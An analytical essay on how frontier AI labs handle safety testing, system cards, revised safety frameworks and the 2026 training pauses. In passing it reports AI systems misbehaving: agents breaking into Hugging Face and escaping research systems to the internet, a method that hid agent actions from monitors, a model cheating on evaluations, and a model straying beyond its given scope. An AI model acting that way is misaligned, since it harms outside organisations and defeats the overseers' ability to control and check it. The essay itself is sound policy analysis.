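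Single-prompt tests and refusal rates are the easiest safety tests to automate. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that they may miss how models behave as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

A better defence of shorter tests is that each new model now differs less from the last. A lab that releases seven models a year and tests each for two weeks spends 14 weeks a year on testing, about half the time OpenAI spent on GPT-4 alone. Some of what the lab learns also applies to the next model. But small changes add up, and a series of short tests could miss a danger that takes months to find in any version.

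Safety testing needs compute as well as time. Anthropic has published a figure for one week of July 2026, when 6% of its research computing went to safety, according to Globaia. The true share is somewhat higher, because Anthropic classified work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. A single week can't show whether the share has fallen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

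### How long outside testers get

Outside testers often publish how long they had with a model, so that time is easier to establish than the time a lab spends on its own tests. Most of the following figures come from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and the GPT-5 figure comes from METR.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
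| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |

The testing times in the table do not fall steadily. METR got four weeks with GPT-5 only a few months after the Financial Times reported tests of a few days. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before the launch, which left OpenAI some time to act on SecureBio's findings. The table covers different testers doing different work, and GPT-5.5 is its only model from 2026, but it suggests that one to four weeks is normal.

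How much outside testers can learn depends partly on what they are allowed to see. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, including one without its guardrails, along with its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR (2026) still could not reliably measure how long a task the model could complete, because it cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve what METR published.

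The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own testing campaigns, in which outside experts attacked the safeguards, had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

Short tests can also leave a lab unsure of its own results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model in February 2026 but thought the company's testing process was breaking down. In one test of how well the model could subvert its overseers, Anthropic had not drawn out its full ability, which undermined confidence in the low score. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex, but no evidence connects the weak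 test to that timing.

More time for testing would not solve everything. Researchers told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often fail to predict what a model will do in the real world. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external evaluators get access too late. It notes that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during development, so testing the finished model could not have prevented the attack. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the OpenAI example supports its argument.

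On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that they had less access than employees.

Labs also use their models internally before they sell them. Brinton calculates in *If it's not safe for the public* that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR measured Anthropic's recent progress at about 29 points a year, so a 5-point lead is about two months of progress. Anthropic was therefore not releasing everything as soon as it worked. But a hidden lead of two months can also intensify a race, since rivals may assume the worst about models they cannot see.

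*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of ten days of safety testing, perhaps rising to 90, before a lab may use a powerful new model, even internally. A lab would then lose nothing to its domestic rivals by waiting. The ten-day minimum is longer than SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

### Late and missing system cards

A system card, or model card, is a lab's report on a model's tests and known risks. If the lab publishes it after the launch, the public can use the model before learning what the tests found.

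- **GPT-4o.** OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and the card in August, about 12 weeks later.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google opened the model to users on 25 March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. It said that the first version was experimental and that it had carried out safety tests before releasing it.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI published no card for this model in April 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Epoch's index supports that, since GPT-4.1 scored about 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.
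- **Grok 4.** xAI released the model in July 2025 and a card about six weeks later.
- **GPT-5.4 Pro.** OpenAI's card of March 2026 covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not the Pro version, which then had the highest score on Epoch's index. The excuse for GPT-4.1 would not work here.

A system card published after launch doesn't prove that the tests were late, because a lab may finish testing before launch but need more time to write up the results. A card published on time may also contain incomplete analysis. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day the release began. Six days later it revised the section on whether the model behaves as intended, adding that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable.

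### Labs with and without a cloud partner

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released models more often than labs with a rich parent or owner, as we would expect if cloud bills push labs to release models quickly. From November 2025 to June 2026, OpenAI released five main models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released five, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Google released two models in its Pro line, though it also released smaller Flash models, and Meta released one flagship, Muse Spark.

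The difference has other explanations, however. OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except AI, so they would want frequent launches even if they owned their data centres. Meta was rebuilding its AI team after its Llama 4 models disappointed, which would leave it with less to release. Google sped up later, releasing three Gemini 4 models in nine days in November 2026.

The labs look more alike in how they treat safety and react to rivals. Google and OpenAI each declared a code red. Google launched Bard over its reviewers' objections, and OpenAI apparently moved up the release of GPT-5.2. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all published safety reports late, while Anthropic, which has enormous cloud commitments, has generally published its reports on launch day. Cloud commitments are therefore probably not the main reason for late reports, because if they were, Anthropic should have one of the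 worst records and Google one of the best.

Rivalry therefore explains sudden changes of plan better than partnership does. Partnership may still contribute to the regular launches at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the five labs are too few and too different to measure its effect. xAI and Google also had their own commercial reasons to hurry. Google, for example, had to protect its search business from ChatGPT.

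OpenAI released its main models less often after its contract with Microsoft was loosened on 27 April 2026. Between GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.5, which came out four days before the new terms, it released one every 40 days on average. Its next three flagship models (GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) came after gaps of 77, 56 and 75 days, an average of 69. The slowdown is consistent with the pressure argument, but two events explain it more directly than any change in what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The government's request delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns.

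## Safety promises that were changed or not kept

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to put safety ahead of beating competitors in certain circumstances. Their most detailed promises are in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities each lab tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Each lab writes its own framework and can change it. Changing a promise openly isn't the same as breaking it, but a promise does little for safety if the lab drops it as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

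### OpenAI's pledge to help a competitor

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it feared a race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

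Five years later, in a 2023 essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI still listed the pledge, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. The pledge does not appear in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). An index.vn article calls this a 180-degree shift on competition and quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that it is now "a much larger force in the world".

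Earlier that month, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. On that view, helping any single project to win would be a mistake. But Euronews treats the post as a clue to why OpenAI now talks less about AGI, not as a stated reason for dropping the pledge.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge while it was in force. The pledge applied only if somebody else got close first, and OpenAI would have decided whether that project was careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI came nearest to joining with such a rival in November 2023, when Reuters reported that the directors who had just fired Altman had approached Anthropic about a merger. The two companies did not merge.

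OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This matters less than the loss of the Charter pledge, because a mission statement commits a company to very little.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years. This was less than many people assumed, because it excluded compute secured later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and later tripled its supply to 300, the promise would still cover only 20 units, or under 7% of the new total.

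Even so, the team apparently never came close to getting its promised share of compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had not said whether it would supply the compute evenly over the four years or mostly towards the end, so it could have argued that most of the compute was not yet due. But Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

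Altman's first reply to Leike's public complaints accepted that OpenAI had a lot more to do and did not mention the 20%.

This is the clearest broken promise in the record, because OpenAI named an amount and a team, and people who knew the team say it didn't get that amount. It also comes close to supporting the pressure argument, because it involves a particular safety team with fewer resources than it should have had. But the chips could have gone to ChatGPT's users, to training the next model or to other research, and no public document shows where they went. OpenAI also hasn't blamed a competitor or cloud costs.

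### OpenAI's clause about careless competitors

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It replaced this in April 2025 with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework*, which has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

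The second version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

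OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival would increase the danger to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own precautions could achieve. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes this as responding to shifts in the field.

The conditions are fairly strict, but they may not prevent safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose two careful labs have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. If both careful labs had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. The first condition should rule this out, but each lab could argue that its own change adds little to the existing danger. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and it would have to say so if it did.

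The clause drew criticism at once, according to Fortune (2025). Other critics thought the whole framework was too weak. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by sorting what the framework demands, encourages and merely allows. The framework's text partly supports that conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, or somebody he chooses, makes the final decision on each release and doesn't need the internal safety group to take part, though the board may reverse the decision. This leaves room for carelessness, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was careless.

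In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

### The rewrite after Hugging Face

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. Both statements were tested in August 2026.

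On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), two events prompted the rewrite: OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

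The April 2025 rules did not clearly forbid this. They required safeguards against misbehaviour before OpenAI used a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. OpenAI gave monitoring as an example of a possible safeguard, but had written that its examples were not a checklist.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards it would need. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, so OpenAI seems to have reached the Critical level before finishing the update it had expected to make first. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August, and it specified safeguards before releasing Astra two days after the announcement. On a generous reading, OpenAI kept the more important promise, to halt until it had suitable safeguards, but was late in updating the framework.

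### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

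Some early changes were small. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it completed one set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

In May 2025, Anthropic also revised its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the standard easier to meet, because sophisticated insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop. The change came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

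Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide measures because the total danger depends on several developers. It argued that if one paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

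The company gave the press shorter versions of the same reason. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic kept three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
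|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
| Every competitor with such a model has a strong safety case | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall precautions |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

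"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could double the pace of AI progress. None of these promises to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several labs have similarly capable models and at least one lab is careless.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so "broke" is too strong for the change itself. But people who trusted the company because of the pledge, including some of its employees, have good reason to feel misled.

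### Later versions and a threshold reached

Anthropic has since made several smaller changes. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, keeps the appendix on competitors and makes clear that the company may still choose to pause, although nothing obliges it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

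On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the pause pledge, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with a substantial part of the doubling due to automation. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

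The decision was close. In August Anthropic had reported a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR later interpreted her colleagues' wider investigation as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

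The old policy had a similar threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI development, so the pledge to pause could well have applied in November. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead plans to do ambitious security research, record all its critical development work, examine its models' behaviour more systematically and publish reports for outside review. These plans are substantial, but Anthropic can keep training new models while it carries them out.

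### Clauses at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the framework did not require the company to confirm that a rival had released anything dangerous. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has recently suggested that without regulation, no company can slow down alone.

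Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depends on what rivals do, though less explicitly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the danger. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise might not cover a model that offered only what a competitor's model already offered.

xAI was late to publish any final rules. It released a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline. When the final framework appeared in August 2025, one of its conditions for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A standard that low is easy to keep and offers little protection.

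### How outsiders have scored the labs

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores what each company had disclosed against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

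These scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do. A company with excellent security could get zero because it keeps the details secret, which may be sensible. OpenAI's high score also does not reflect its failure to give the Superalignment team the resources it promised, because that promise was not on the list.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company survey, and eight outside experts graded the companies.

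| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |

No company scored above D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control. The experts judged safety practice as a whole, so the grades are weak evidence of whether a company kept its promises. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite and the Hugging Face attack. The institute's position on AI may influence which indicators it chooses.

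### Promises kept and strengthened

Anthropic's new policy includes a public list of safety goals, which it describes as targets instead of hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to be able, by January 2027, to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find them. Anthropic built an automated system and declared the goal met in October 2026, nearly three months early. It judged the result itself, though it had set the test in advance.

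Anthropic has also given outsiders more access, letting METR examine unreleased models' scores and interview staff. METR's conclusions were unflattering: it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's founders accepted many of these conclusions. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, partly to avoid showing others how to speed up.

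Anthropic also made a new rule that a model which advances the frontier may not help build its successors for 14 days after training, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic imposes the shorter period on itself while its rivals have no such rule.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin reports that its new monitoring checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds roughly 20% to the compute a training run needs. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

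In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added a requirement that a model pass a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. It tightened its rules while competition was intense, but only after its own model had attacked another company.

### The reasons that labs give

| Change | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
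|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests less often (2024) | Short intervals led to rushed tests | Impractical rule |
| OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework (2025) | It has other rules for persuasion | Better knowledge of the risks |
| OpenAI adds its clause on careless rivals (2025) | A rival could limit what its safeguards achieve | Rivals' behaviour |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (2026) | One lab can't control the total risk, regulation is weak, and fixed lists of safeguards are too rigid | Rivals' behaviour, lack of regulation and impractical rules |
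| OpenAI rewrites its framework (2026) | Its models had outgrown the old rules | Better knowledge of the risks |
| OpenAI does not supply 20% of compute (2023–24) | None known | Unknown |
| OpenAI leaves out its Charter pledge (2026) | None known | Unknown |

The labs cited rivals as the reason for the two changes that could allow them to keep going when they might otherwise have to stop. This is unusually direct evidence for the claim that rivalry weakens safety commitments, because the labs gave the reason themselves. But competition is also a more respectable reason than wanting money, so the labs might cite it whether or not it was their real reason.

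No lab has said that it weakened a promise because of what it owed a cloud company. Anthropic comes closest in its policy, where it writes that its safety goals can require sacrifices and conflict with its "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Google DeepMind has a similar clause about rivals but no outside cloud partner, so a lab can adopt such a clause without owing anything to a cloud company.

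The law may be another explanation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that these frameworks helped to shape regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California can now fine a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, which gives lawyers a reason to make promises vaguer. This explanation fits Anthropic's rewrite poorly, because Anthropic puts its California obligations in a separate document.

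### When one lab's halt makes things worse

Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge is the best defence any lab has offered. Anthropic argues that if the most careful lab stops development, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be in more danger. Whether that is true depends on how much less careful the rival is and how much of its lead the careful lab gives up.

In this invented example, a careful lab has one rival, which never slows down. The careful lab has a 60% chance of building the most powerful AI first, with a 10% risk of disaster if it does. A halt would let it cut that risk to 5%, but would lower its chance of being first to 50% if the halt were short, or 40% if it were long.

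| Risk of disaster if the rival is first | Length of halt | Total risk without the halt | Total risk with the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Long | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| 20% | Long | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 20% | Short | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| 12% | Long | 10.8% | 9.2% |

In the second row, for example, the total without a halt is 60% × 10% plus 40% × 20%, or 14%. The defence works when the rival is far more dangerous, but fails when the rival is only slightly more dangerous or the halt is short.

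On the Safety Index, OpenAI received the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind only a slightly lower one, so Anthropic's nearest competitors don't look far more dangerous. xAI and Meta did much worse, but a halt by Anthropic would help them only if they could overtake all three of these labs. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Anthropic could therefore lose its place among American labs by pausing for a few weeks, without a Chinese lab taking the lead.

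The example also assumes that rivals ignore the halt. In Gan's model they slow down only a little, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that a credible commitment to caution would make rivals more careful. If that is right, dropping the pledge removed one of its main benefits, its effect on rivals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading lab can improve the whole industry by example. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the leading lab has the most influence and that being ahead also speeds up the field. That acceleration is a more serious concern given METR's finding that Anthropic's development has roughly doubled in speed. A careful lab that sets a faster pace may leave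 every lab, including itself, less time for safety work.

Each lab can also believe that it is more careful than the others. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all keep developing AI for this reason, none of them stops, even though at least two of them are wrong.

The defence justifies some weakening. An unconditional promise to halt could do harm if a reckless competitor were about to take the lead, and a lab should be able to suspend it then. But Anthropic gave up its pledge before the situation it feared had arisen, when it could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that case. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, though flawed, applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

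The argument also doesn't cover promises that would barely slow a lab down. A lab could publish test results on time, protect its models from insiders and monitor them during training without letting a competitor take the lead. Keeping its promise to the Superalignment team might have slowed OpenAI a little, but the company never claimed that breaking the promise made the world safer.

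## When labs have delayed or stopped, and what it cost them

According to the pressure argument, a lab will seldom hold back while its rivals carry on. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back at least once. How far these cases count against the argument depends on why the labs held back and what they gave up.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses came after AI agents in testing or training got past the limits meant to contain them and sometimes broke into other organisations' computers.

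| Action | Stated trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Sales, and some work on GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (August) | Apparently, incidents in cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Sales and other training |
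| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its best models (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Sales and security tests |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in safety evaluations | No October release; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic delays its next model's pretraining (November) | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | Sales and smaller experiments |

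OpenAI's August pause covered training that prepares models for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources into safety at the same time. The pause did not visibly delay OpenAI's releases. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor was shorter than the gaps for the flagship models released before and after it.

In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training after 11 days. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times'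 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes three weeks after training resumed.

OpenAI says the September pause did it real competitive harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), but it is not known to have published a figure. Its payments to Microsoft rose that quarter, so its business was probably still growing. Subscriber numbers would be a poor guide to the harm, because OpenAI was already turning customers away before the pause began. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity.

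Shelving GPT-6.1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI. If the company would otherwise have released the model in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship. Anthropic and Google both overtook OpenAI's existing flagship on some measures before GPT-6.2 arrived. OpenAI may also have missed a chance to raise capital. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reports that Altman signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with its stock-market listing amid mounting safety risks. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion.

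### What Anthropic's delay could cost

Anthropic announced its pretraining delay on 30 November. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

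He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delayed model would probably not have gone on sale until 2027, so nobody can measure the loss yet, but earlier figures allow rough estimates:

- **Position.** At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, rivals would gain about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is less than the uncertainty around a single model's score.
- **Revenue.** Going by the earlier estimate of what new models added in the third quarter, selling a similarly successful model six weeks late would forgo about $2.5 billion, or more if customers left.
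- **Bills.** Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 average about $8 billion per six weeks. It can use much of the capacity for customers or smaller experiments, but most of the bills continue.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary. Investors did not appear alarmed, but the rise does not show that they welcomed the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy shares.

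Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so customers already had a recent model to buy.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed the launch of its Muse AI over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Neither the length of the delay nor its cost seems to be public.

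### Did the labs stop despite competition?

OpenAI's two training pauses are weak evidence that a lab will put safety ahead of competition. Both came after its agents had escaped their limits. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another attack could have led to lawsuits, stricter rules and lost customers, so a company that cared only about profit might also have stopped for 11 days.

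OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence, because the company gave up a product over results from its own tests. But in those tests, the model reportedly did not reliably stay within the scope it was given, which is also a commercial defect because few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions.

Anthropic has the strongest claim to have stopped by choice. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic made that decision before the attack on Hugging Face, but this account of what it gave up is its own and came months later.

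Tech Trenches also argues that outsiders can't verify the pretraining delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the security work is good enough. But the delay is probably real, since Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus a postponement of more than a month, and could be sued if that was false. A stronger criticism is that Anthropic kept releasing the products it needed for current revenue. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. Anthropic held back a future model when it had ample cash and its existing models were selling well.

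No cloud partner is known to have urged a lab to slow down or speed up in any of these cases. Judging by the contracts, a short pause would probably cost the partners little. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it is training models, and Microsoft's income from its share of OpenAI's revenue falls only if OpenAI's sales fall. But the minimum payments make waiting expensive for the lab, so a partner can add to the pressure to continue without asking for anything.

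### The race to the top

Amodei justifies giving up revenue or part of a lead by arguing that a careful lab can improve the industry by example. He calls this the race to the top, and writes that it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The lab shows that it can adopt a responsible practice and still succeed, and rivals copy the practice to compete for staff and customers. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques the lab publishes, and its reports on risk help the public judge every lab.

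The best evidence for this is the spread of embedded evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, though Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing it to. OpenAI also published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was copying.

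But labs can also copy each other in weakening their safety commitments. Within about a year, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their safety promises depend more on what rivals do. If competition for staff and customers strongly rewarded caution, these changes should have driven some of them away, yet Anthropic's sales grew enormously in the months after it changed its promises.

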